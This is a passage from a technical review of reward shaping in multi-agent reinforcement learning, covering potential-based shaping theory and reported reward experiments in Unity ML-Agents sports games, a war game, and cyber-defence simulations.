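Facing terms have the same weakness if the script rewards turning toward the ball but doesn't penalize turning away, because the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by turning back and forth. Rewarding every step spent facing the ball avoids this loop, but it creates a survival bonus for facing the ball. Rewarding a defender for every step it stands between the ball and the goal also creates a survival bonus.

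The way out is to charge for a retreat what the approach paid. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the form this must take. The developer gives every state a score $P(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F = \gamma P(s') - P(s).$$

Over an episode that ends at state $s_T$, these additions sum to

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t &= \big[\gamma P(s_1) - P(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2 P(s_2) - \gamma P(s_1)\big] + \dots \\
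&= \gamma^T P(s_T) - P(s_0).
\end{aligned}$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and the route doesn't affect the total. If the potential is 0.1 far from the ball and 0.2 near it, stepping forward gives $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.098$ and stepping back gives $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.101$. After discounting, the two steps add up to about −0.002. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so $P(s_0)$ is the same for every policy.

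That leaves the potential of the last state, which discounting shrinks to nothing if the game never ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the game does end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state, or the leftover amount can change the best policy. For example, a striker might settle for a draw with the ball near the goal because that ending has a high potential.

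The time penalty is an example of what goes wrong. If every non-terminal state has potential $C = c/(1-\gamma)$ and every terminal state has potential zero, each ordinary step gives a reward of $\gamma C - C = -c$, which is exactly the time penalty, and the final step gives $-C$. A plain time penalty omits this final $-C$, so it adds $C$ to the result of every finished game.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only at the goal. If the potential is set to zero at the end, all attempts that fail to reach the goal have the same return, however close they came. The researchers chose to keep nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

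Two mistakes are easy to make in an ML-Agents script. One is to leave out $\gamma$ and give the plain difference $P(s') - P(s)$ as the reward, which is $(1-\gamma)P(s')$ too high at every step. Under the correct formula with $\gamma = 0.99$, a striker who stands still at a potential of 0.5 loses 0.005 per step, or a discounted total of 0.5 over endless play. The plain difference removes this penalty, so waiting in a high-potential position becomes more attractive than it should be. The $\gamma$ in the script must also match the discount factor in the training configuration. The other mistake is to overlook how the final step affects ratings. That step's reward includes $-P(s)$, and the toolkit uses the sign of the last reward to determine the result, so a goalless draw that ends from a position with potential 0.3 counts as a loss. Keeping all potentials between −1 and 1 ensures that wins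 and losses are recorded correctly, but draws can still be misrecorded.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies of a single agent unchanged. They also proved that any other state-dependent shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but the developer can't rule out harm without knowing the game.

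In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the guarantee to several learners. They hold the other players' policies fixed and consider one player. Shaping changes that player's return by $-P(s_0)$ whatever it does, so its best response stays the same. This is true for each player, so a set of policies is an equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without shaping, no matter how many players receive it. Lu and colleagues proved the converse for games as well.

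Each player can have its own potential. An attacker's might rise as the ball nears the goal, and a defender's as the defender moves between the ball and the goal. The two shaping rewards may not cancel at each step, but over a whole game they add only a constant to the players' combined return. This kind of shaping therefore can't give the players the common interest that one-sided hit bonuses create.

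The guarantee covers which equilibria exist, but not which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small cooperative game. Player 1 can take a safe route with a reward of 9, or lead both players to a state where each picks one of two actions. They get 10 if their picks match and −10 if they don't. For each kind of reward, Devlin and Kudenko ran 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

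| Shaping | What the players learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching picks in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching picks in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe route |
| Plain bonuses, not potential-based, that favour mismatching | Mismatching picks |

The misleading potential reduced matching to 0%, but the players still ended at an equilibrium of the original game. With the plain bonuses they did not, because a bonus of 30 raised the reward for a mismatch from −10 to +20, which made it better than a match.

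This danger is smaller in a two-player zero-sum game, because all equilibria have the same expected payoff. A potential might lead a striker to a different style of play, but not to an equilibrium with a worse expected result. The same is not true of teammates, because two strikers who must agree on who runs left and who runs right face much the same problem as the players in this experiment.

Lu and colleagues' proof also helps explain how potential-based shaping speeds up learning. It lowers the equilibrium value of every state by exactly $P(s)$. The same shift applies to PPO's value function, which predicts returns under the current policies. Once it has learned the shifted values, the surprise at each step is

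$$r + \gamma P(s') - P(s) + \gamma\big[V(s') - P(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - P(s)\big] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

the same as without shaping. The potential therefore makes a difference only while the value function is still inaccurate. Devlin and Kudenko proved a related result for Q-learning, in which shaping is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at $P$.

A good potential is a good early estimate of the value of a position. Lu and colleagues note that the equilibrium value function would be ideal, but a developer who already had it would have little need to train the agents. The developer has to use a rough estimate of how likely an attack is to score, which can become outdated as the goalkeeper improves. The classical theorems assume a fixed potential, although Bahrpeyma cites later work that extends them to potentials that change over time.

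The practical benefit of potential-based terms may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, with no opponent. They sped up learning only slightly more than ordinary shaping did, but they were much less sensitive to their scale, which makes them easier to tune.

### Curiosity and imitation

ML-Agents can also generate its own rewards. The developer turns them on in the configuration file, and each has its own discount factor and a strength that multiplies the reward.

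The curiosity reward is the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network, and rewards the agent where the copy is poor. Both rewards draw the agent toward unfamiliar situations and usually fade as those situations become familiar. They may help an attacker score its first goal sooner. However, they may also reward a goalkeeper for letting the attack break through, if that situation is unfamiliar. An opponent that keeps changing may also keep the rewards from fading. These last two effects are plausible but untested here.

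The strength of a curiosity or RND bonus is easy to get wrong because Unity sets both to 1.0 by default, while the typical range is 0.001 to 0.1 for curiosity and 0.001 to 0.01 for RND. A developer who turns on curiosity and leaves the default gets a bonus at least ten times stronger than usual. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a way to convert such bonuses into a potential-based form so that they don't change the best policy.

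Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) rewards an agent for playing like recorded demonstrations. A network learns to distinguish the agent's play from the demonstrations, and the agent's reward rises as the two become harder to tell apart. In ML-Agents this reward is never negative, so it also acts as a survival bonus, with the effects on defenders described earlier. GAIL favours the demonstrator's habits, even against an opponent who has learned to beat them. Unity recommends a strength below about 0.1 if the demonstrations are imperfect, so that the game's own reward dominates.

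Behavioural cloning, the toolkit's other imitation method, trains the policy directly to copy recorded actions instead of adding a reward. The developer can set it to fade out after a given number of steps. It changes where the search for a strategy starts, but not which strategy is best under the reward. Unity says it has not extensively tried curiosity, RND or GAIL with MA-POCA, its trainer for teams.

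### Is shaping worth the risk?

Shaping can help because an agent may never earn a reward that is given only for winning. Suppose an untrained striker scores in one episode in 1,000, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If PPO updates the network after every 20,480 steps, only about one update in 50 includes a goal, and the rest provide almost no information about how to score.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid faced this problem in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with the bases at full distance, a random policy captured one too rarely to learn from wins and losses. They solved this without reward shaping by starting the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widening the gap in five stages, moving on each time the agent won at least 60% of its games against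 a random opponent. A Unity developer could do much the same by starting the striker close to the goal.

The final agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, and its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Outcome rewards alone can therefore be enough for superhuman play, even in games that average about 730 turns.

Shaping still sped up training. Straka and colleagues compared the two rewards in four runs each, with one GPU per run. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, enough to win about 63%, and the best unshaped agent ranked above two of the four shaped ones. The researchers suspect that the gap would keep narrowing, but they did not run the comparison longer.

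An earlier Generals.io agent, by two of the same researchers, used potential-based shaping and won 71.9% of its games against an unshaped version. They reported that without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. In theory this shaping does not change the game's equilibria, so the difference must come from how far and in which direction each agent's strategy moved during its limited training.

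The argument against shaping is that a developer's hints can make the agent perform worse. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compared rewards for agents that defend computer networks of 2 to 50 machines. Sparse rewards produced the best defenders with the lowest worst-case risk, while the dense rewards common in that field biased what the agents learned. But these sparse rewards were more frequent than rewards for scoring a goal, because a defender could collect them often as long as the network remained uncompromised. The result also may not apply to attackers, because they have to find a way to take something that a defender usually has from the start.

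In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, making the attack harder made successes rarer and slowed the attacker's learning. Reward shaping partly offset this and made results vary less between runs. But it could also change the policy that the agents learned, and the researchers concluded that it needs careful tuning.

Shaping rewards can still cause problems when they are chosen automatically. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained several agents to find paths across a shared map while a second process learned a shaping reward by ranking their attempts. The agents learned more efficiently, but when they explored too little, the policies and the reward sometimes oscillated as each changed in response to the other.

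For a developer with one GPU and a few days, the Generals.io comparison is probably the closest guide, and it favours potential-based shaping. With more compute, or an easy way to start episodes near a goal, there is much less reason to add other terms to a win/loss reward.

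## How has play changed when the reward was changed in Unity games?

Developers at Unity, students and hobbyists have changed the rewards in several ML-Agents games and described how the characters then played. Most of them changed other things at the same time and trained only one agent or team per reward, so their reports offer ideas about what a reward might do but little proof.

### Soccer

Unity's two-against-two Soccer game originally had fixed positions, with one network for the two strikers and another for the two goalkeepers. Cohen said the positions were there to make play look reasonable. After he removed them in early 2020, all four players had the same reward (+1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and −0.0003 per step). In the video he published, they still behaved somewhat like strikers and goalkeepers, with one going forward while its teammate dropped back.

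That reward has no term for position. Cohen attributes the roles to each player observing where its teammate is, so that when one runs toward the ball, the other covers the goal. This is plausible, but he didn't report training players without that observation to see whether the roles disappeared. He also didn't report the training length, the number of runs or how often the roles appeared.

The reward soon changed again. In March 2020 andrewcoh (2020), apparently Cohen's GitHub account, proposed a code change (pull request 3699). The game would still add up a time penalty of 1/3000 per step but subtract the total only from the winner's reward. A goal at step 300 then earns 0.9 and a goal at step 2,700 earns 0.1, while conceding gives -1 at any step. He wanted to reward players for winning faster without rewarding them for losing faster, and he reported that the trained players looked "much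 more stable defensively".

He credited the new penalty for the better defending, but this is open to doubt because the old penalty was already far too small to make conceding on purpose worthwhile. The same pull request also adjusted the training settings and added an optional bonus for touching the ball, which a training schedule could switch on. Any of these changes could have improved the defending.

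HemantKumar01's *Football RL Striker Agents* describes the later version of the game, which still applies the time penalty only to the winner. The reward is 1 minus the accumulated time penalty for scoring a goal and still −1 for conceding one.

In an enlarged version of the game, a hobbyist gave only the blue team an "aggressive" reward for moving forward, chasing the ball and facing the goal. After about 1.96 million steps of training with MA-POCA, the blue players pressed forward noticeably more than before, while the red team stayed unchanged. This result is easy to believe because the reward encourages pressing forward. It is much less clear whether the blue team played better, because the hobbyist published no scores and a team that chases the ball can leave its own goal open.

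### Strikers against a goalkeeper

Pull request 3699 also introduced Strikers Vs. Goalie. In andrewcoh's proposed code, each striker loses 1/3000 per step whatever the result, and the goalkeeper gains the same amount. Unity's documentation gives the amount as 0.001. A goal is worth +1 to the strikers and −1 to the goalkeeper.

The time terms give the strikers slightly more reason to score and the goalkeeper slightly more reason to avoid conceding. Both effects are small compared with the reward or penalty for a goal after discounting, but much larger in the undiscounted total. At 0.001 per step, a goalkeeper that concedes at step 2,000 collects 2.0 in survival bonuses and loses 1.0 for the goal. Its total for the episode is +1.0, so a developer who looked only at the total could mistake the defeat for a success.

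The game shows how a developer can use time terms in the reward to give an attacker and a defender opposite incentives about how long play lasts. Unity didn't publish a version without these terms for comparison, and there is no evidence of how much they change the agents' play.

### Tennis

An early version of Unity's Tennis game rewarded cooperation. According to *Collaboration and Competition*, a project built on that version, an agent got +0.1 for hitting the ball over the net and −0.01 for letting it drop or hitting it out. An agent that returned one ball and then missed the next still gained 0.09 overall. Both players did best by keeping the rally going, so they had little reason to hit difficult shots.

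By 2020 Unity was presenting Tennis as a competitive game for self-play. In pull request 3699, andrewcoh reported that he had added a time penalty and that the agents were "now much more aggressive". This is the most direct statement by a Unity developer that a reward term changed a style of play, but it is weak evidence because he made other changes at the same time. He adjusted the training settings and removed a rule under which a serve into the net lost the point, which he suspected of giving the agents "weird biases" and making the game boring. He also didn't define "aggressive" or give figures for rally length or shot speed.

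It isn't clear whether the penalty survived. Cohen moved the tennis changes to a separate proposal, and the merged version, Unity's *StrikerVsGoalie and SoccerTwos env improvements*, has only the soccer games in its title. The titles of his later code changes mention a bonus for hits, a time bonus for the loser, a larger network, a new observation of the ball's bounce and a stronger downward force on the ball. In August 2020, James_Initus looked at the tennis example and found a reward only for scoring points. Tennis did move from a cooperative reward to a competitive one, but this history doesn't show how much of the change in play came from any single term.

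### Dodgeball

*ML-Agents plays DodgeBall* (Berges, 2021) introduced a team game with two modes. In Elimination, a player is out after two hits, and a team wins by getting every opponent out. In Capture the Flag, a team must carry the other side's flag back to its own base, and a hit stuns a player for ten seconds and makes them drop the flag. Unity trained both modes with MA-POCA and self-play.

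| Event | Elimination | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting an opponent (thrower only) | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| Winning (whole team) | +1, plus the fraction of time remaining | +2 |
| Losing (whole team) | −1 | −1 |

A hit is worth a tenth of a slow win in Elimination but only a hundredth of a win in Capture the Flag. Berges didn't explain the difference, but it may come from the rules. Elimination limits the number of hits, because each opponent leaves after two. In Capture the Flag, players who are hit come back, so a team could keep collecting hit rewards and ignore the flag.

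Players need balls to hit anyone, but neither mode rewards picking them up. Berges worried that rewarding pickups in Elimination might lead agents to concentrate on collecting balls instead of throwing them at opponents. He preferred to let the agents find their own strategies, even if training took longer. He presented this as a design principle and didn't report a run with the pickup reward, so his prediction remains a reasonable guess.

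Agents trained with the same reward can play very differently after a long run than after a short one. In Elimination, where the reward stayed the same throughout training, the agents at first threw balls almost at random. After 40 million steps they aimed better but still wandered around and fought opponents one at a time. After another 120 million steps they were much more aggressive and sometimes charged into enemy territory as a group.

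In Capture the Flag, after 14 million training steps, the agents hit each other but never captured the flag. By 30 million, they could bring it back to their base, though the players without the flag didn't seem to contribute much. By 80 million, some guarded their own base or chased whoever had taken their flag, while others waited in the enemy's base to pelt the flag carrier when it returned.

The two modes differ in their rules and aims as well as their rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Berges reported that rules alone could change tactics. When balls were scarce, agents held on to them longer to keep them from the enemy. When agents always knew where their enemies were, they stayed together as much as possible. Unity retrained the agents after such changes, without rewriting the AI code.

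A proper test would be fairly easy to set up. *Showcase environment for ML-Agents*, the game's code page, describes settings that adjust the reward from the trainer, including flag bonuses that are zero by default. Unity used the defaults for its published results.

### Volleyball

Volleyball has had more reward trials than the other Unity games, largely because of Ultimate Volleyball, a free project by Joy Zhang. In its first version, two agents shared one policy and each got +1 for hitting the ball over the net. After about 20 million steps they could keep a rally going, but they hit easy balls to the centre of the court. *Competitive self-play with Unity ML-Agents*, a tutorial for the project, points out that the reward encouraged them to keep the ball in play.

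The tutorial then replaced this reward with +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The agents learned to serve, then to return the ball, and then to play more competitive shots, including some toward the edge of the court. But even after about 80 million steps, they served and returned less reliably than the earlier agents.

The style changed as one would expect from the rewards. A return that the opponent can't reach stops the agent from earning more reward under the first reward function, but wins the point under the second. The drop in reliability is harder to interpret. The win/loss reward is rarer, which slows learning, but the opponents were also hitting harder shots, which are more difficult to return. The tutorial introduced self-play together with the new reward, so part of the change may come from the different opponents.

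Marran's (2021) University of Tartu thesis, *Developing a Volleyball Game with an AI Opponent Using Reinforcement Learning*, used the same win/loss reward in a two-dimensional game. Marran kept this reward because it gave the "most adequate models" in testing, but published no results for the rejected ones. The trained agent won all 42 recorded games against ten surveyed players and 21 of 30 against Marran, who knew the controls much better than they did. Asked to choose up to two adjectives for the agent's style, eight of the ten players chose "aggressive".

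This reward has no term for aggression. Marran's agents probably look aggressive partly because of the game itself, in which a block at the net almost guarantees a point. They learned to block early under every group of training settings, and a block looks aggressive because it sends the ball down at high speed. A developer who wanted a gentler opponent might do better to weaken blocking than to add a penalty.

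Marran also ran the only repeated trials among these volleyball projects, but they compared training settings and kept the reward fixed. Marran trained four agents for 5 million steps with each of three groups of settings. The agents trained with the settings from Unity's Tennis example could serve and return an attack, while the others hit the ball only once, at the start of a rally. Because settings alone can make this much difference, a change in play may not be due to the reward when a developer changed both together.

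Coding errors can affect a reward even when its design stays the same. Marran found several bugs that had badly disrupted training by showing each reward on screen as an agent received it. Agents began to play intelligently only after Marran fixed these bugs.

### Penalties in volleyball

In a Hamburg course project from the winter of 2021/22, Göllner, in *A competitive 3D-Volleyball-Game using Reinforcement Learning with Unity ML-Agents*, began with +1 for winning and −1 for losing and then tried several additions. Her final reward included:

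- +0.2 for playing the ball over the net
- +0.02 for playing it close to the net
- +0.0002 for touching it
- −0.001 for hitting it out of bounds

Göllner published curves for three notable runs, each planned to last 20 million steps. One added a small penalty at every step, following Cohen's example from soccer, and performed very poorly. Another used the toolkit's initial settings and didn't improve at all. The third, with adjusted settings, improved steadily. Göllner didn't show that the first and third runs had the same settings apart from the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the poor performance. She also didn't include a curve for the plain win/loss reward, so it's unclear whether her additions helped.

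Rallies grew longer in Göllner's best run. She took this as a sign of skill, and the rising Elo rating supports her interpretation. But a player earns at least 1.0 for five returns over the net, as much as for winning the point, and both players can earn this reward in the same rally. Longer rallies could therefore also mean that the agents had learned to keep the ball in play for the reward.

Byberg's Barcelona thesis, *Implementation of multiple collaborative agents using reinforcement learning* (2024), comes closer to a controlled comparison of rewards. Byberg extended Zhang's project to two players per side. He wanted long, friendly rallies, so he rewarded shots over the net rather than scoring. He also penalised players 0.5 for entering their teammate's part of the court and 0.01 for every frame they stayed there.

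Byberg compared this reward with two stricter versions, training each from the beginning and publishing one curve for each.

| Penalties from the start | What Byberg reported |
|---|---|
| Wrong position only | The fastest learning |
| Wrong position and jumping | No progress |
| Wrong position and shots out of bounds | Players became too cautious about hitting the ball |

Byberg attributes the jumping result to the players learning to avoid jumping before they discovered that it could also lead to reward. Untrained players choose their actions at random, so they jump often and rarely hit a good shot. Byberg later used a penalty of 0.1 per jump, so ten jumps cancel the reward for one successful shot.

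The curves show cumulative reward, which is a slightly unfair measure because an agent with an extra penalty gets a lower total for identical play. But that can't explain a curve that never rises. The bigger weakness is that each reward was tested in only one run, so the results could be due to luck.

Byberg then introduced the same penalties in stages. He penalised jumping after 30 million training steps and added a penalty of 1 for shots out of bounds after 90 million. The players' reward fell sharply when the second penalty began but recovered quickly, and rallies became notably longer. In another version, he removed the jumping penalty when he introduced the out-of-bounds penalty, and the players gradually went back to jumping too much. This suggests that the jumping penalty had been suppressing the habit, although he changed both penalties at once.

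More training didn't always improve play. In one long run with the reward for shots over the net, the players learned to land the ball on top of the net, where it kept earning them points. The ball then got stuck, and the game stopped.

The clearest contrast in the thesis is between players Byberg rewarded for shooting over the net and players he rewarded for passing to a teammate. He counted what each group did in 100 games, combining both teams' actions.

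| Players | Shots over the net | Passes | Games ending out of bounds | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for shooting | 934 | 8 | 68 | 120 million |
| Rewarded for passing | 15 | 682 | 87 | 170 million |
| One trained shooter and one trained passer per team | 162 | 74 | 12 | None together |
| One shared network, with a different reward for each role | 331 | 298 | 26 | 270 million |

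The first two groups also differed in training length and in what they observed, but those differences are too small to explain a gap between 8 passes and 682. When Byberg put a trained shooter and a trained passer on the same team, they coordinated badly, because the passer had learned to receive balls from its teammate and the shooter from across the net. Few of their games ended out of bounds, but this isn't a sign of good play, since the other 88 ended with the ball on the floor.

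The shared network did much better, with about three shots and three passes per game. It trained for far longer than either specialist, and in the situations it would later face. A developer who wants an attacker and a defender on one team should therefore train them together, even if each has its own reward, because agents trained separately have no practice playing with each other.

### Attackers, defenders and wanderers

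The chip designer Arm built a demonstration called Candy Clash, in which two teams of rabbits fight over eggs. Each rabbit can be an attacker, a defender or a wanderer. Rabbits in all three roles look the same, receive the same 244 numbers as observations and have the same actions and network structure. Arm trained separate network weights for each role, using a different reward function for each. The attackers went for the egg and largely ignored the opposing rabbits.

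Arm published videos of cooperative behaviour among its attackers, defenders and wanderers, but no comparison with other rewards. The attackers trained against the defenders, and the wanderers trained against each other. Arm's sample code gives a group +2 for a win, −1 for a loss and no final reward when time runs out. Its configuration limits the attackers and the defenders to 50 million steps each.

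The bodies and observations are identical, so the differences between roles must come from training. The reward was an obvious part of that training, but the attackers also practised against defenders, which the wanderers never did, so some of the contrast may come from the opponents.

Arm then trained a separate "planner" network that switches rabbits between the three roles during a match. Against a team of only defenders, it gradually turned almost all of its rabbits into attackers. In a larger match, it sent attackers deep into enemy territory and then changed them into defenders or wanderers, which then attacked the opposing rabbits from behind. A game can therefore change its style of play mid-match without retraining the agents, by switching between policies trained on different rewards.

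### A combat squad with a language model

Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, had a language model choose the tactics for a squad of five fighters. Every five seconds during play, the model receives a short description of the fight and picks one of four tactics: surround, attack aggressively, flank or retreat. The choice is added as an extra number to each fighter's observations. The language model does not adjust the reward, and the fighters' network no longer changes because training is over.

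The fighters share one PPO policy, and their opponent is a single scripted character, so only one side learns. Each fighter gets 0.5 for damaging the opponent and −1 for dying. If the squad wins, each survivor gets 5, and if the whole squad dies, each fighter gets −2. Fighters also get 0.001 per step for surviving and up to 0.01 per step for being close to the opponent.

Nair and Karim trained one squad on these rewards alone. They gave the other squad a randomly chosen tactic in each episode and an extra shaping reward for following it. For example, a fighter told to surround the opponent earned more for standing to its side, and one told to retreat earned more for keeping its distance.

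The first attempt to train the second squad collapsed after about 1.6 million steps. The retreat tactic had come up against an opponent that also kept its distance, so both sides backed away, and the fighters collected shaping rewards without fighting. The rewards explain why. Let $x$ be the distance to the opponent as a fraction of the maximum. If the original retreat reward was twice the corrected one, the two distance rewards together were

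$$0.01(1 - x) + 0.01x = 0.01,$$

the same at every distance, so they gave the fighters no reason to approach. Nair and Karim halved the retreat reward, which made the sum $0.01 - 0.005x$ and restored a small incentive to move closer. They also stopped using the retreat tactic in training against the two opponents that could retreat themselves. The next run finished its 3 million steps without a collapse, but they didn't test which of the changes was responsible.

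They then played each squad 100 times against each of three scripted opponents. The "balanced" one switches between attacking, retreating and hunting.

| Opponent | Wins without the language model | Wins with it | Average episode without it | Average episode with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8% | 8% | 77.7 s | 66.5 s |
| Evasive | 90% | 93% | 78.3 s | 70.5 s |
| Balanced | 11% | 24% | 104.1 s | 105.8 s |

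The second squad improved most against the balanced opponent. Against the aggressive one, it won no more often and its fights were shorter. Nair and Karim suggest that its fighters spread out when they should have concentrated their attack.

Nair and Karim describe the language model as the only experimental variable, but the second squad had also trained with the extra shaping rewards. Those rewards may explain much of the result, especially since the language model chose "surround" in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, with little variation between opponents. A squad with the same training and a permanent instruction to surround might have done just as well. They acknowledge this and propose testing it next. They trained only one usable model of each kind, so the 600 test fights can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

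### How much each kind of report can show

None of these projects reports several training runs under each of two rewards with everything else the same. The table sorts them by how close they come to that standard. A case counts as a controlled comparison if its author meant to keep the rest of the game fixed, even if something else also changed.

| Kind of evidence | Cases | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
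| Controlled comparison | Byberg's early penalties; Nair and Karim's two squads | That play differed between two training set-ups in one game. With one run each, chance remains a possible cause, and the squads differed in both reward and guidance. |
| Before-and-after report | The winner-only penalty in soccer; the "aggressive" soccer team; the time penalty in tennis; the switch to winning and losing in volleyball; Göllner's penalty per step; Byberg's staged penalties | That play changed at about the time the reward did. This gives a developer something to test, but other changes or further training may explain it. |
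| Single demonstration | Roles in soccer; Strikers Vs. Goalie; both dodgeball modes; Marran's volleyball agent; Arm's rabbits | That agents can learn a behaviour under a given reward, where the author reported one. It can't show that they needed that reward, or that another would have produced something different. |

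## Do attackers and defenders respond differently to the same kind of reward?

None of the Unity projects changed the same reward term for an attacker and then for a defender. Researchers have tested much the same question, mostly on other platforms, including a war game, simulated computer networks and a drone simulator, though one study used ML-Agents. They didn't change one term for each side in turn either, but their results show how much two sides can differ under similar rewards, and some help explain why.

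### One war game, three rewards

The closest experiment is *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project by Wang and Soatto. It simplifies a strategy game that the research organisation RAND designed to help defence planners think about limited resources and uncertain threats. An offensive and a defensive player act simultaneously in each of 20 turns. They have different aims, and each observes 23 numbers describing its own position and resources and some public information. The report seems to be from 2026, although its footer reads 2025, because the mentors in Stanford's *cs224r final projects*, which includes it, match the spring 2026 course staff. *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 8 June 2026 as the due date for that course's reports.

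Wang and Soatto trained agents under three rewards. One encoded the game's scoring rules, a loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost version discouraged unnecessary or expensive actions. They kept the rules, actions and starting conditions fixed, and changed the training method as little as possible.

Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, then switched to self-play against frozen snapshots, much like self-play in ML-Agents. The policies used PPO and had a memory of earlier turns. In the evaluation, every snapshot of one side played every snapshot of the other.

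Under the game's own scoring, later policies consistently beat earlier ones. Wang and Soatto fitted a straight line to each side's Elo ratings, with $C$ as the number of training steps in millions:

$$\text{Elo}_{\text{attack}} = 433 + 1.397\,C, \qquad \text{Elo}_{\text{defence}} = 860 + 0.769\,C.$$

Attack gained 139.7 points per 100 million steps and defence gained 76.9. Attack also improved more predictably. Its scores were typically 42 points from the fitted line, compared with 131 for defence. The report counts roughly 50 generations of policies in one place but starts these fits at generation 140 in another, so it isn't clear exactly which policies the lines cover.

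Defence improved more slowly than attack but ended with a higher rating, near 2000 compared with near 1600. If both sets of ratings come from one pool, as the tournament suggests, the last defender should beat the last attacker in about ten games out of eleven. Wang and Soatto gave defence more training to make up for its slower progress. With equal training, the fitted lines would cross at about 680 million steps, and attack would lead from then on.

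The two altered rewards didn't produce better strategies. Agents often became passive, many games ran out of time, and both sides sometimes learned to protect their score instead of trying to win. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards caution, so the extra terms reward it a second time. This is consistent with how draws work, since both sides can benefit from a draw if each would lose more reward from a defeat than it would gain from a win. A penalty for acting has a similar effect, because a player who does less loses less reward. Neither term was potential-based, so the best strategies weren't guaranteed to stay the same.

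Wang and Soatto planned to compare playing styles under the three rewards, but only where later policies reliably beat earlier ones. Neither altered reward met this condition. The paper also doesn't report passivity separately for attackers and defenders, so the experiment can't show which side responds more strongly to loss aversion or action costs.

Wang and Soatto did not give the sizes of the added reward terms, and smaller ones might have been harmless. Some of the trouble could also have come from the training method. In an earlier version, ratings rose, collapsed and only partly recovered until Wang and Soatto added a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy.

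### A "zero-sum" game whose rewards don't cancel

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, an attacker tries to break into a computer by sending repeated requests to one of its vulnerable ports. The defender can limit traffic, set traps or close ports. The study states that the attacker's reward is always the negative of the defender's, but its reward tables don't match this.

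| Attacker's event | Reward | Defender's event | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful break-in | +100 | Successful defence | +100 |
| Hitting a trap | −80 | Closing a port | −40 |
| Changing network address | −8 | Limiting traffic to a port | −12 |
| Cancelling an attempt | −4 | Limiting traffic from an address | −8 |
| Attempting a break-in | −0.25 | Blocking a normal request | −8 |
| Scanning a port | −0.125 | Setting a trap | −4 |

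The listed rewards are not zero-sum, because one side's gain isn't always matched by an equal loss for the other. The defender loses 40 for closing a port, but the attacker gains nothing. A break-in earns the attacker 100, but the defender's list includes no penalty for it. The code may contain transfers that the tables leave out. Even if those transfers made the rewards cancel at every step, the two sides' goals wouldn't be exact opposites. The attacker's discount factor is 0.95 and the defender's is 0.90, so their discounted totals could still differ in size.

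The study reports that the defender's reward averaged about +30 to +40 in extended training, and +300 to +600 once it had more complex strategies. But under the published tables, a defender could collect several rewards for successful defence and lose nothing when an attack finally got through. This weakens the study's evidence that defenders dominate.

Win rates are better evidence, and the attacker's was near zero under the standard settings. The defender therefore stopped most attacks, but the attacker may have had little incentive to attack. A break-in takes at least 300 requests. If each attempt sends one request, the penalties total 75, which is most of the reward of 100 for breaking in. At 400 requests, a setting the study also tried, they cancel the whole reward. Discounting weakens the incentive further, because at a factor of 0.95, a reward of 100 that is 300 steps away is worth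 about 0.00002. An attacker maximising that return would do best to keep scanning, the action with the smallest penalty. This remains only a possibility, because the study doesn't make clear how many requests an attempt sends in one step.

The two sides also differed in what they could see and how they learned. The defender observed the history of requests and the activity of each address, which the study considers a structural advantage. Its learning rate was twice the attacker's, and it reduced random exploration sooner. The rules mattered too, since attackers succeeded more often without traps, but the study gives no success rates for that comparison. Its settings also list 20,000 training episodes, while it describes defender dominance over 50,000. The result shows that one defender did well in one environment, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from these other advantages.

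### Rewards for defenders

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the rewards. They gave it a description of a simulated network and reward tables based on expert advice, then asked for versions suited to an aggressive attacker, a stealthy attacker and a more proactive defender. The defender could place a decoy machine, remove one or do nothing.

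The expert table gave the defender a penalty of 20 for placing a decoy. The language model's first proactive version instead gave a reward of 20 for a decoy, plus a recurring reward of 2, and a penalty of 5 for doing nothing. After further prompting, the model produced a second version with a penalty of 5 for either choice and smaller recurring penalties. For the attacker, the experts set the reward for the final damaging action at 50. The aggressive version raised this to 150 and the stealthy version cut it to 15, both with a recurring reward of 50.

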